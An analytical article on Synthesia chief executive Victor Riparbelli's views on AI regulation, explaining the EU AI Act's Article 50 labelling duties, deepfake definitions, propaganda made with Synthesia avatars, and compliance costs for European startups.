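# Victor Riparbelli on the EU AI Act and the labelling of AI-generated content

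## Riparbelli, Synthesia and what the AI Act requires of AI-generated video

Victor Riparbelli is a Danish entrepreneur and the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company whose software makes videos with AI-generated presenters. He founded it in 2017 with Steffen Tjerrild and two computer scientists, Lourdes Agapito and Matthias Niessner. He has described himself as pro-regulation, and he has also called the European Union's rules on AI "stupid". Those are mainly the rules in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 of the Act affects his product most directly. It requires companies to mark AI-generated content and, in some cases, to tell viewers about it.

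A Synthesia customer types a script and picks an avatar, a realistic digital presenter, and the software produces a video of the avatar speaking the script. Many of the stock avatars are based on footage of paid actors, and customers can also commission avatars of their own staff. Most customers are businesses, which use the videos for training, internal announcements and product explanations. In January 2026 Synthesia announced a $200 million funding round at a $4 billion valuation, roughly double its valuation a year earlier. It had more than 500 staff at the time.

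Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI-generated video whether or not anyone intended harm. It covers the forged politicians and voice-cloning fraud that the public mostly worries about, and also Synthesia's everyday output, which is more like a course on expense claims.

### Who owes what under Article 50

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Synthesia is therefore a provider, and a company that publishes a video made with Synthesia is a deployer. If Synthesia advertises itself with one of its own avatars, it is also a deployer. Synthesia is based in London, but the Act still applies to it because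 the law covers providers anywhere in the world that sell their systems in the EU.

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, define interaction as a two-way exchange in which a person can put something to the system and the system responds to it. An avatar that answers a viewer's questions interacts in this sense, but a recorded video does not, however lifelike its presenter.

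The AI Act's central duty for Synthesia is in Article 50(2). *Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A machine-readable marking is a signal that software can find but viewers do not see, such as a watermark hidden in the picture or a signed record attached to the file. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is feasible, given cost and the state of the art. The European Commission treats marking and detection as one obligation, so a provider that embeds a watermark but gives nobody the means to read it has not complied. If a video has a soundtrack, the provider must mark both the picture and the sound.

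An exception covers systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the customer's material. The Commission's examples include noise reduction, minor cropping and colour correction. The exception does not cover generating realistic speech in a specific person's voice or realistic video of events that did not occur. A talking avatar built from a typed script is new content, and it is difficult to see how a provider could present it as editing.

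Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a deepfake. It also requires them to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption, so a company must disclose a deepfake video even if a manager has checked all of it.

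Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest when they first interact with the system or see the content, and in line with any applicable accessibility rules. The European Commission rules out notices that viewers can easily miss, such as a line in the terms of use. A notice at the start of a video will often be enough, but if people are likely to start watching partway through, the deployer should repeat it later where possible.

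### What counts as a deepfake

Riparbelli uses "deepfake" to mean malicious impersonation, as most people do. The Act's much wider definition covers any picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered, if it resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and someone would wrongly take it to be authentic or truthful. The definition does not mention malice, consent or damage. The European Commission states explicitly that the test is objective and does not depend on intent to deceive.

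The Commission interprets "existing" persons in the definition to include invented people, as long as the simulated person "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". It counts "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" among them, so an ordinary-looking invented presenter is covered, but flying humans and dragons are not. On a plain reading of "existing", a video fronted by an invented presenter would fall outside the definition, because the presenter's face resembles no existing person.

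That is a generous interpretation of the text. The Commission reasons that invented but believable people can deceive as effectively as copies of real ones, which is sound with regard to fraud but fits less well with the word the legislature chose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point. Before they appeared, *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) warned that the Act's unclear wording could make its exceptions too broad or too limited. The dispute may not matter much for many of Synthesia's stock avatars, since an avatar modelled on an actor resembles an existing person in the ordinary sense.

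To be a deepfake, content must resemble something real and also seem authentic or truthful when it is not. The Commission accepts that even photorealistic content may not give a false appearance if its intended and foreseeable audience does not expect authenticity. A provider assessing content under Article 50(1) considers an average viewer, but a deployer must consider the actual range of people likely to watch, including those who know little about AI. Content that gives only that part of the audience a false impression may still count as a deepfake.

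The AI Act has a lighter disclosure rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Purely informative or commercial content does not qualify, and a video that is partly creative and partly informative is treated as informative, so a compliance course with a few jokes would not qualify either.

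### Dates and fines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave some providers more time to mark their output. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to do so, while newer systems had to comply from the start.

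The extra time covered only marking and detection under Article 50(2). Deployers got no extension, so for four months a company could be required to show viewers a visible label on a video before the provider of the AI system that made it had to add an invisible mark.

Breaches of Article 50 carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, such as large banks. Under the amended penalties article, which Eduverse reproduces in *Remedies and penalties*, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a qualifying company with a turnover of €100 million, this reduces the maximum from €15 million to €3 million. Synthesia has more than 500 staff, too many for the EU's SME category, which is limited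 to companies with fewer than 250, but it could still be a small mid-cap, depending on its accounts.

These are maximum fines, and the authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how far the company cooperated. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

### A training video in Frankfurt

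Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to teach its staff to recognise money laundering. Its training department writes a script, chooses a realistic stock avatar in Synthesia and puts the video on the intranet, where nobody outside the bank will see it.

The bank is the deployer. The employee who typed the script is not a separate deployer, because she acts under the bank's instructions, and the bank would still be responsible if it hired a freelancer to type it. But if the bank had ordered a film from an agency and left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, then on the European Commission's reading the bank would not be a deployer.

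Article 50(1) imposes no duty here because the video does not respond to its viewers. If the bank added an avatar that answered questions, Synthesia would have to build in a notice informing staff that they were talking to an AI system. Synthesia might argue that no notice was needed because this was obvious. The Commission accepts that argument for internal assistants whose users are properly trained and know that they are using AI, but it wants the exception limited to cases where almost no doubt remains. A convincing human face makes the argument harder to sustain.

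Synthesia must mark the video under Article 50(2). The Commission allows a narrow exemption for business output that meets all of the following conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or technical instructions. It must be intended only for a limited, pre-defined group of professionals inside the organisation, and there must be safeguards against its leaving the company. A bank could meet the conditions about audience and access, but a video of a presenter explaining money laundering to several thousand employees is hard to describe as strictly technical. Even if the exemption applied, it would relieve only Synthesia of its marking duty.

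The bank is responsible for the visible label, though Synthesia can make the task easier by offering a ready-made one. The bank cannot rely on Synthesia's watermark, because an employee watching the video cannot see it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, confirms that viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. Machine-readable marking helps platforms and investigators trace a file's origin, while the label informs viewers who have no reason to check.

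The bank could not show that its video isn't a deepfake by arguing that the avatar depicts nobody in particular, given how the European Commission reads "existing", or that the video stays on the intranet. The Commission made no exception for internal videos, and one of its examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. It did make an exception for text that circulates only inside an organisation, which needs no label because it does not count as published.

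The bank's best remaining argument rests on what its staff expect. Those who have sat through a dozen avatar-led courses may no longer suppose that the presenter is a real person, and a bank need not plan for audiences it could not reasonably foresee. The argument has some force, because the chief executive in the Commission's example is a real individual whose supposed words matter to the people hearing them, which is hardly true of an anonymous presenter reading out a list of warning signs. But the workforce will include new recruits who have never seen an avatar, and the Commission regards even fully AI-generated film actors as likely to give a false appearance of authenticity. A bank's lawyers would probably advise adding a label, since it takes only a line of text.

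The label should appear when the video starts. If the intranet lets staff jump straight to the third chapter, the label should appear there too. Videos that the bank generated before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, although the Commission encourages companies to add one. If the training department corrects a script and generates the video again, the new version needs a label.

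## His argument for regulating harmful uses and not the technology

Riparbelli wants the law to punish people who do harm with AI and to leave the technology largely alone. He made this argument in *On Regulation of Synthetic Media* (2023), an essay on Synthesia's blog, and returned to it in *The future of filmmaking* (2024), a podcast interview with the software company Intercom. In the interview, he said he was "actually pro-regulation" and had spent a lot of time with regulators in the EU and the UK.

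Synthesia dates the essay 13 October 2023, but some of it may be older. Riparbelli never mentions ChatGPT, and his examples include the face-swapping app Reface and the open-source program DeepFaceLab, both well known by 2021. However, his figure of more than 3,000 Synthesia videos a day supports the later date, because a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2023) gave about 10,000 a month in March of that year. The date matters when judging his claim that almost all misuse came from open-source tools, because by February 2023 journalists and researchers had traced several propaganda videos to Synthesia.

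### Intent, outcomes and old crimes

Riparbelli argued that "intent, not the technical details" determines whether someone is making malicious use of a technology, be it AI, a car or a smartphone. He feared that regulators preoccupied with deepfakes would miss the wider shift towards AI-generated content, most of it harmless.

In the interview he talked about outcomes instead of intent. Someone who posts a fake video as a joke may intend no harm and still ruin a colleague's reputation. A prosecutor has to prove what the joker was thinking under an intent-based law, but only what happened under an outcome-based one. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, focused on consent in an article for Fortune (2024). He quoted a woman named Loiek, whose image someone had manipulated so that she appeared to say things she would never condone. She called this a violation of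 her "personal autonomy", an objection that doesn't depend on the maker's intent, and asked for "stringent regulations".

Riparbelli next argues that the harms are mostly old crimes. He listed harassment, discrimination against minorities, fraud and "meddling in our democracy", and noted that people have forged letters and documents for centuries. His argument fits fraud well. In April 2023 California's financial regulator, the DFPI (2023), ordered Maxpread Technologies to stop offering unqualified securities. Maxpread claimed to trade crypto assets with AI, promised investors at least 0.6% a day and passed off an AI-generated avatar as its chief executive. According to CoinMarketCap, the avatar was called "Gary" and came from Synthesia. The regulator acted under ordinary rules about securities and misrepresentation, without needing a law about AI.

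Meddling in democracy is a much vaguer offence. A misleading video that praises a government is legal in many countries, and that government is unlikely to prosecute anyone over it.

Some scholars also doubt that deepfakes are just a faster version of something old. In *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (2022), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that deep learning not only improves on earlier methods but also makes new kinds of audiovisual media possible. The legal scholar Bart van der Sloot, in *Regulatory challenges for deepfake technologies*, saw a need for new regulatory standards. A new medium does not necessarily create a new crime, so Millière's argument does not refute Riparbelli's premise. But Millière also observed that such media are "increasingly trivial to produce", which is harder for Riparbelli to answer, because police and courts that could handle a few skilled forgers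 may not be able to handle thousands of unskilled ones.

Many lawyers share his general view. The International Bar Association's *Synthetic media* reported calls for lawmakers to focus on harms. It quoted Dana Green, senior counsel at The New York Times Company, who said that the problems deepfakes cause did not yet "come up that often". The article contrasted this approach with China's 2023 law, which requires labels on AI-manipulated media and the consent of the person depicted.

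### Where AI begins

Riparbelli also argued that nobody can draw a clear line between AI-made and edited content. His main example was a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed drunk. Its makers had slowed down real footage with ordinary editing software. He asked whether the term "deepfake" covers a Photoshopped picture, a selfie with a Snapchat filter, or a family photo from which a phone has removed a stranger.

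Technically he has a point, and it has become stronger. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a 2026 paper, describes the boundary as "increasingly blurred", because people now combine AI generation with conventional retouching and then compress the result for online platforms. But the paper also suggests judging an edit by whether it merely improves a picture or changes who someone appears to be, or what the picture could be used to prove. The slowed Pelosi video fails that test, and the family photo probably passes. The AI Act's exception for standard editing is similar, since it depends on how much the system changes the material.

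However, the Act adds the condition that AI generated or altered the content, which Riparbelli criticized in the interview. He said that under some of the EU's proposals, a deepfake made with AI would be illegal, while one made with visual effects and no machine learning would be "okay".

He was right that the EU treats deepfakes differently from fakes made by hand. Under Article 50, a campaign that manually slowed down a rival's speech would not have to tell viewers. But he was wrong that the rules make deepfakes illegal, because Article 50, like the Commission's 2021 proposal, requires disclosure and does not ban them. Laws on fraud and defamation apply to both kinds of fake.

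There is a reasonable case for the different treatment in machine-readable marking. A provider such as Synthesia can mark every file automatically, and tools that produce realistic footage cheaply are the ones most likely to flood the internet with it. The case is weaker for the visible label, because a viewer who mistakes a fake for real footage has the same interest in a warning whichever software produced it. The EU could have required disclosure of any realistic fabricated footage, although this would also have burdened every studio and advertising agency that uses visual effects. The difference in treatment will probably matter less as ordinary editing and effects software comes to include AI.

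### What he would do instead

The essay ends with three recommendations. Governments should update existing laws and close the gaps in them. They should consider heavier penalties for people who use AI to create harmful fake imagery, just as a hateful motive increases the penalty for an existing crime. Companies should take reasonable steps against misuse, such as moderating content and verifying identity.

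The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. To add an AI penalty, a court would have to decide whether the offender had used AI, and he says that line cannot be drawn. Because he reserved the penalty for "advanced AI manipulation", the court would also have to decide what counts as advanced. If two people told the same lie about the same victim, the one who used AI would get the longer sentence, which is the disparity he complained about in the EU's proposals. The comparison with hate crime doesn't help, because hatred is a motive and AI is a means, so the use of a weapon would be a closer parallel.

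He could answer that a judge needs to draw the line only after someone has committed a crime, with evidence about how that person made the fake, whereas Article 50 makes thousands of companies classify their videos in advance. Classifying them in advance is more work, but if a judge can tell whether AI made a video, a regulator usually can too. Des Traynor, the Intercom co-founder who interviewed him, suggested, perhaps half-seriously, a simpler rule under which someone who commits fraud ten times as fast would go to jail for ten times as long. The penalty would depend on the amount of harm, so the law wouldn't need to define AI.

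His third recommendation places a demand on companies that supply the technology, and he gave a good reason for making it compulsory. In the Intercom interview he warned of a "competitive race to the bottom" and said that having no content moderation is "a fantastic growth strategy" for any business that deals in images, video or text. If so, careful companies will lose customers to careless ones until the same rule applies to all of them. That rule would have to apply before anyone had committed a crime, and to firms with no bad intent.

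### Thresholds for large models

Riparbelli was harshest about rules based on model size, which he called "just a waste of time". His example was a US executive order of October 2023, which he said would put models above a certain size through an approval process. In fact, the order required developers to notify the government and share safety test results if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but they did not need permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

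He objected that any such limit would soon be out of date. He predicted that within six months someone would "for sure" train a model a tenth of the size and twice as powerful.

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The US order instead used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For a typical language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data therefore needs about the same compute, so a smaller model can still be above a threshold.

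*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means developers can reach a given level of capability with a sixth of the compute after one year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and of ten in about 15 months. Those figures assume the model does not also become "twice as powerful", a phrase with no agreed measure. If Riparbelli meant compute, he was right that the requirement is falling but much too optimistic about how fast. If he meant parameters, he may have been closer, because developers can train a small model for longer or on the output of a larger one.

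Evidence from 2026 supports his broader point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the US threshold would not have covered them even if it had survived.

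The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and Kaplan's figure does not show how many of those models exceed it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. The legislature anticipated the "game of cat and mouse" that Riparbelli described by letting the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

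To keep covering equally capable models, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by about six each year. After two years it would be near 3 × 10^23, which many more developers can reach. A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. Article 50 has no size threshold. Synthesia must mark its videos however small its models are, so this part of his argument does not apply to the rules that affect his company most.

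### Propaganda made with Synthesia

The main objection to punishing harmful uses is that punishment comes after the harm, and only if someone can find the offender. One interviewee told Coda Story that much deepfake abuse is anonymous. Digitalis, a consultancy, similarly complained that existing laws lead to late and piecemeal enforcement. Synthesia's own customers had provided good examples of this problem by early 2023.

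In late 2022 the research firm Graphika found a pro-Chinese influence operation promoting videos of fictitious newsreaders. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* described this as the first time the firm had seen a state-aligned operation promote footage of AI-generated fictitious people, and attributed the footage to the platform of a British company, Synthesia. The videos, from an invented channel called Wolf News, praised Beijing's role at a global summit and criticised US inaction on gun violence. Riparbelli took full responsibility for the lapse, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, and Synthesia banned the customers. At the time, four people were responsible for catching such violations.

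In January 2023, avatars with American accents appeared in videos urging support for the military junta in Burkina Faso. According to Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup in West Africa* (2023), a man who reposted one of them said he had found it on WhatsApp and had not known that AI made it. Synthesia identified and banned the user who had made the videos but refused to give a name. One of the avatars had also appeared in a Synthesia promotional video, telling viewers that the company's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation".

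The Venezuelan videos reached more people. An invented channel called House of News used Synthesia avatars to claim that reports of the country's poverty were exaggerated. The videos drew hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, and state television also broadcast them. YouTube suspended five accounts. The Financial Times report in The Irish Times also mentioned political disinformation made with Synthesia in Mali in January 2023, but gave no details.

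It is unclear how many people these videos persuaded. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, told Vice she would be surprised if anyone really fell for the ones from Burkina Faso, while the head of a Venezuelan monitoring group thought House of News could be very persuasive. Either way, the videos are a difficulty for Riparbelli's argument, because a Venezuelan prosecutor would be unlikely to charge someone for flattering the Venezuelan government, and a British one would struggle to name the offence. The only sanctions were account bans, imposed after the videos had circulated.

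The cases also weaken his claim, for which he gave no figures, that almost all misuse came from open-source projects. That may have been true of face-swapped pornography, but commercial products have since become a large part of the problem. Digitalis cites the explicit deepfakes that people made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, without the consent of those depicted.

Riparbelli acknowledged that intent was hard to detect. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that, when shown a Wolf News video, he said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation" and called on policymakers to set rules for such content. He told Vice that "no system will ever be perfect" and that the Burkina Faso scripts contained no explicit language, so moderators needed a deep understanding of the context to recognise the problem.

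Synthesia responded by restricting what customers can make. The company checks identity and consent before it creates an avatar of a real person, and Riparbelli told Fortune (2024) that nobody could use Synthesia to clone a person from a YouTube video. Synthesia later described an outside test in which someone tried this with a video of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the system blocked the attempt. The company also screens each script before it generates the video. After the Venezuelan case, it banned all content in the style of a news report. By July 2024, it allowed news content only from news organisations with an enterprise subscription, according to GZERO Media (2024). That October, it limited political content to enterprise customers with a custom avatar (Voica, 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*).

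Intent hardly appears in these rules. They sort videos by topic, type of account and consent because a moderator can check those but can't check a customer's intent. They also block a lot of lawful speech. Synthesia told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that its terms go further than the law requires, and Voica told GZERO Media that the company is "not a marketplace of ideas". A private company can restrict lawful speech more easily than a state can, but it is still controlling content at the point where the technology makes it.

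Voica (2026) wrote in *Why we're partnering with Cinder* that Synthesia's automated tools reviewed about 11.6 million items in 2025 and removed 841,957, roughly 7%. The company closed 787 accounts for repeated violations. Customers filed 12,450 appeals and won about 31% of them, so the system blocks a fair amount of legitimate work. Voica also wrote that when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested several AI video tools in 2026, Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda and crypto scams, while several competitors made them all. The result is encouraging for Synthesia, but none of these figures measures how much harmful material still gets through. The test also suggests that when moderation is voluntary, a customer with bad intentions can switch to one of several other tools.

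Synthesia now also offers avatars generated by an image model. Consent checks cannot work for these because there is no real person to ask. Synthesia acknowledged that this changes where some of the safeguards apply. It prohibits avatars of celebrities, public figures and dead people.

### Altered nude images

As an example of a gap in the law, Riparbelli said that sharing altered nude pictures of someone was not a crime in the UK. This was broadly true of England and Wales when Synthesia published the essay, although Scotland's 2016 offence already covered altered images. The Online Safety Act, which became law 13 days later, made it an offence in England and Wales from 31 January 2024 to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one that only appears to show them. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has also been an offence to create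 such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to create it.

Both offences apply whether the offender used AI or Photoshop, as Riparbelli wanted. But Parliament largely rejected his advice about intent. Under the 2015 offence of sharing private sexual images, prosecutors had to prove that the offender meant to cause distress. The basic offence now depends on consent, and an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation makes it a more serious crime with a maximum sentence of two years.

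The EU also regulated the tools. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, and also covered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December. The ban targets a specific harm, as Riparbelli recommends, but it applies only to AI systems. National criminal law has to deal with someone who makes the same picture by hand in an image editor.

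He objected to this disparity in the interview, but it is easier to defend here. Making a convincing fake nude by hand takes skill and time, while an app lets thousands of people do it in seconds. Many of those people will be anonymous, but a regulator can find the app's developer. A visible label would not help, since the picture humiliates the victim even if everyone knows it is fake. The UK government reached a similar view and said in January 2026 that it would make supplying nudification tools a crime.

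Riparbelli could accept a ban on an app built to undress people in photos, because the app's purpose is evidence of its developer's intent. His principle is less clear about a general image generator whose developer did not intend that use but failed to prevent it. If the law required proof of bad intent, authorities could act against users one at a time, after they had made the pictures, but not against the developer.

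## His complaint about the burden on European startups

Riparbelli also thinks the EU's rules make Europe a bad place to build an AI company, and since 2024 he has repeatedly compared them with the UK's lighter approach.

### From "everyone is fleeing" to "that's changing"

On 16 April 2024 Riparbelli gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was looking into industrial policy. *Oral evidence* (2024) records him asking whether an AI founder would want to be in Europe and answering, "No, absolutely not. Everyone is fleeing." He gave no figures. He called what he had seen of the UK's plans for AI "very reasonable".

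Regulation came last among the obstacles he described, after the larger pool of talent in the US and the weakness of the London Stock Exchange. He also said that matching the US on regulation would not be enough to keep companies in the UK, since the US would still have more capital and talent. He wanted the government to subsidise computing power, open up anonymised public data to UK-based companies and make the public sector use AI.

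He repeated these requests the next day in a Fortune commentary, *The U.S. and China are leading the world in AI innovation* (Riparbelli, 2024). He called the UK's approach "balanced and pragmatic" and praised it for not "preemptively banning certain uses of AI". He did not name the EU or the AI Act, but the Act does ban some uses, such as social scoring. Those bans target harmful uses rather than the technology, which is roughly what he recommends elsewhere.

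He was blunter in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force. UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU's AI 'mistakes'*, the page for a podcast interview, quotes him as saying that EU politicians "don't know what they're talking about" and are "obsessed with their own ideologies". He expected their decisions to harm the EU for decades.

In July 2025 Synthesia opened a new London headquarters. UKTN's *Synthesia's London HQ opening marks a turning point* (2025) reported Riparbelli's view that the EU's loss could be the UK's gain if the UK's eventual AI bill was "in a better place". He would not rule out leaving London. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence regulation update for start-ups* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the UK was still leaving AI mainly to sector regulators.

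His best-known remarks come from Sifted's restaurant interview that same month, *Synthesia CEO Victor Riparbelli* (2025). He said he was no Brexiteer, but that leaving the EU "might turn out to have saved the UK economy" because the country would not have to follow "all these stupid regulations". He also said he loved Europe, had turned down many chances to move the company to the US and wanted to keep it where it was, "but man, they're not making it easy".

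By early 2026 he sounded more hopeful. In *Victor Riparbelli*, an interview published by GV, one of Synthesia's investors, he said EU regulation "can feel like sand in the machine" but added, "that's changing". He welcomed a recent speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and EU-INC, a plan for a single European form of company. His view may not have changed, because an investor's website is a friendlier setting than a lunch with a reporter, and Synthesia was expanding in the EU at the time.

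### The letter asking for a pause

On 30 June 2025 Sifted, which covers European startups, published an open letter asking the EU to pause the rollout of the AI Act. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported close to 30 supporters, including Anton Osika of the startup Lovable and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings. They called the existing timetable a "rushed ticking time bomb" and wanted "a workable implementation plan".

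They were asking for a delay and not for repeal, as FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* made clear. The nearest deadline was 2 August 2025, when duties for providers of general-purpose AI models would begin to apply. The code of practice explaining those duties was still unfinished. (This was a different code from the one on labelling, which came a year later.)

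Founders who backed a rethink wanted different things. In Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025), the chairman of a drone company said the law had become too complex. A co-founder of the music company Epidemic Sound wanted more time so that the EU could protect copyright better. Stronger protection would probably mean more work for AI developers.

It is less certain that Riparbelli signed, because only Sifted reports it. The first Sifted report and FinTech Weekly both named Steffen Tjerrild, Synthesia's chief operating officer, as a signatory. Two weeks later, the interview in Sifted put Riparbelli among the signatories, and a Sifted news story about the interview said he had "added his name". These accounts are compatible, because the first report listed only some of the signatories and he could have joined later. But neither of these later articles quotes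 him saying he signed, and a reporter could easily have mixed up the company's two best-known executives.

Voica, speaking for Synthesia, made a separate argument. He told Sifted that without a "harmonised baseline" each member state would have to interpret and enforce the rules in its own way, "splintering the single market and erecting costly compliance walls". This is an argument for more guidance from Brussels, which is compatible with strict rules. It applies only weakly to the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission itself enforces, and more strongly to Article 50, which national authorities mostly enforce. A pause would help only if the EU used the time to write the guidance, and in the meantime member states might have passed laws of their own.

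Nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" in another letter, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the various appeals, saying "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Five days later, 52 organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission to hold firm, in a letter that the digital rights network EDRi published as *Open letter* (2025).

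### Whether lawmakers understand AI

One of Riparbelli's claims is that the people writing the rules lack expertise. His evidence was a meeting in Brussels with an older member of the European Parliament, whom he did not name. The man arrived with a briefcase, a stack of papers and no laptop, and Riparbelli told Sifted that helping one's grandparents with their phone was "a joy" by comparison. He said he was "completely fine with people wanting to regulate" but could not respect the opinion of someone who did not understand the subject.

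One bad meeting is weak evidence about a parliament of more than 700 members, and politicians who don't carry laptops can still understand a technology's effects. Eva Maydell, one of the members who worked on the Act, said in 2023 that she had tried to reach every AI startup in Europe. Riparbelli's descriptions of EU law were also not always reliable. He told the Commons committee that there had been talk in the EU of "the size of models you are allowed to train", but the Act's compute threshold adds duties without limiting model size.

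There is better evidence that the EU was badly prepared. Stephanie Leonard of the navigation company TomTom, whose founders signed the letter, told Sifted that the Commission was "simply not ready to implement the rules it has drafted". *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, supports her view. It reported slow progress on technical standards and guidelines, and many member states were late in setting up their enforcement authorities. Until a standard exists, companies cannot plan their compliance work around it, even if lawmakers understand AI well.

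### What compliance costs a small company

The claim that compliance burdens small companies most came mainly from the letter's supporters, not Riparbelli. Julia Elf, who co-founded a company with Schildt, told Sifted that bigger companies would "probably be fine" because they could afford lawyers, while startups might not have the resources.

*EU AI Act*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, reports on a survey of more than 100 AI startups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. About half of the startups expected the duties for high-risk systems to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, in line with the EU's own estimate, and another 19% expected to pay more. At least a third of the AI systems might count as high-risk, compared with the 5–15% that the Commission had assumed.

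If a startup with €2 million in revenue spends €250,000 on compliance, that takes an eighth of its revenue. A company with €2 billion in revenue would hardly notice the same cost. Elf's argument holds even if the startup pays less than the larger company, as long as its cost is not proportionally smaller.

However, the survey was commissioned by a group of European AI associations, which had an interest in showing that the law would hurt. The startups were also estimating the cost of a draft. The legislature later exempted some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, so a third is probably too high for the final law. Even so, the startups' cost estimates were lower than some warnings. Piotr Mieczkowski, whose organisation Digital Poland helped commission the survey, suggested in Wanat (2023), *'They'll all go to the US'*, that a startup might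 need $1 million just "to understand what's going on". That is more than twice the top of the range that about half of the startups expected.

The Bertelsmann study is more recent but gives no comparable estimate in euros. Hacker and colleagues conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. They found broad support for the Act's aims but also concern about disproportionate burdens on smaller companies. Because the sample was small and chosen for variety, the study can identify a problem but cannot show how common it is. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. The complaint is still credible, partly because it came from people who otherwise liked the law.

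The Act offers small companies some relief. TechRound's *Experts Comment* lists reduced fees, simplified procedures and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Startups that use another company's model without modifying it usually have lighter duties than the model's provider.

### Which duties fall on Synthesia

Most of these cost estimates do not apply to Synthesia's main product. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, provide for human oversight and show that it conforms to the rules before they sell it. A company that makes training videos with avatars mainly has to meet the transparency duties in Article 50.

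For some startups those duties are trivial. Monika Wyszyńska, co-founder of a Polish app for online meetings, told Wanat that informing customers they were dealing with a chatbot would be "the only impact on us". Synthesia has more to do because it must build marking and detection into its video software and maintain them. But its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by April 2025, according to UKTN. Even €330,000, the top of the range for high-risk systems, would be less than half a percent of that.

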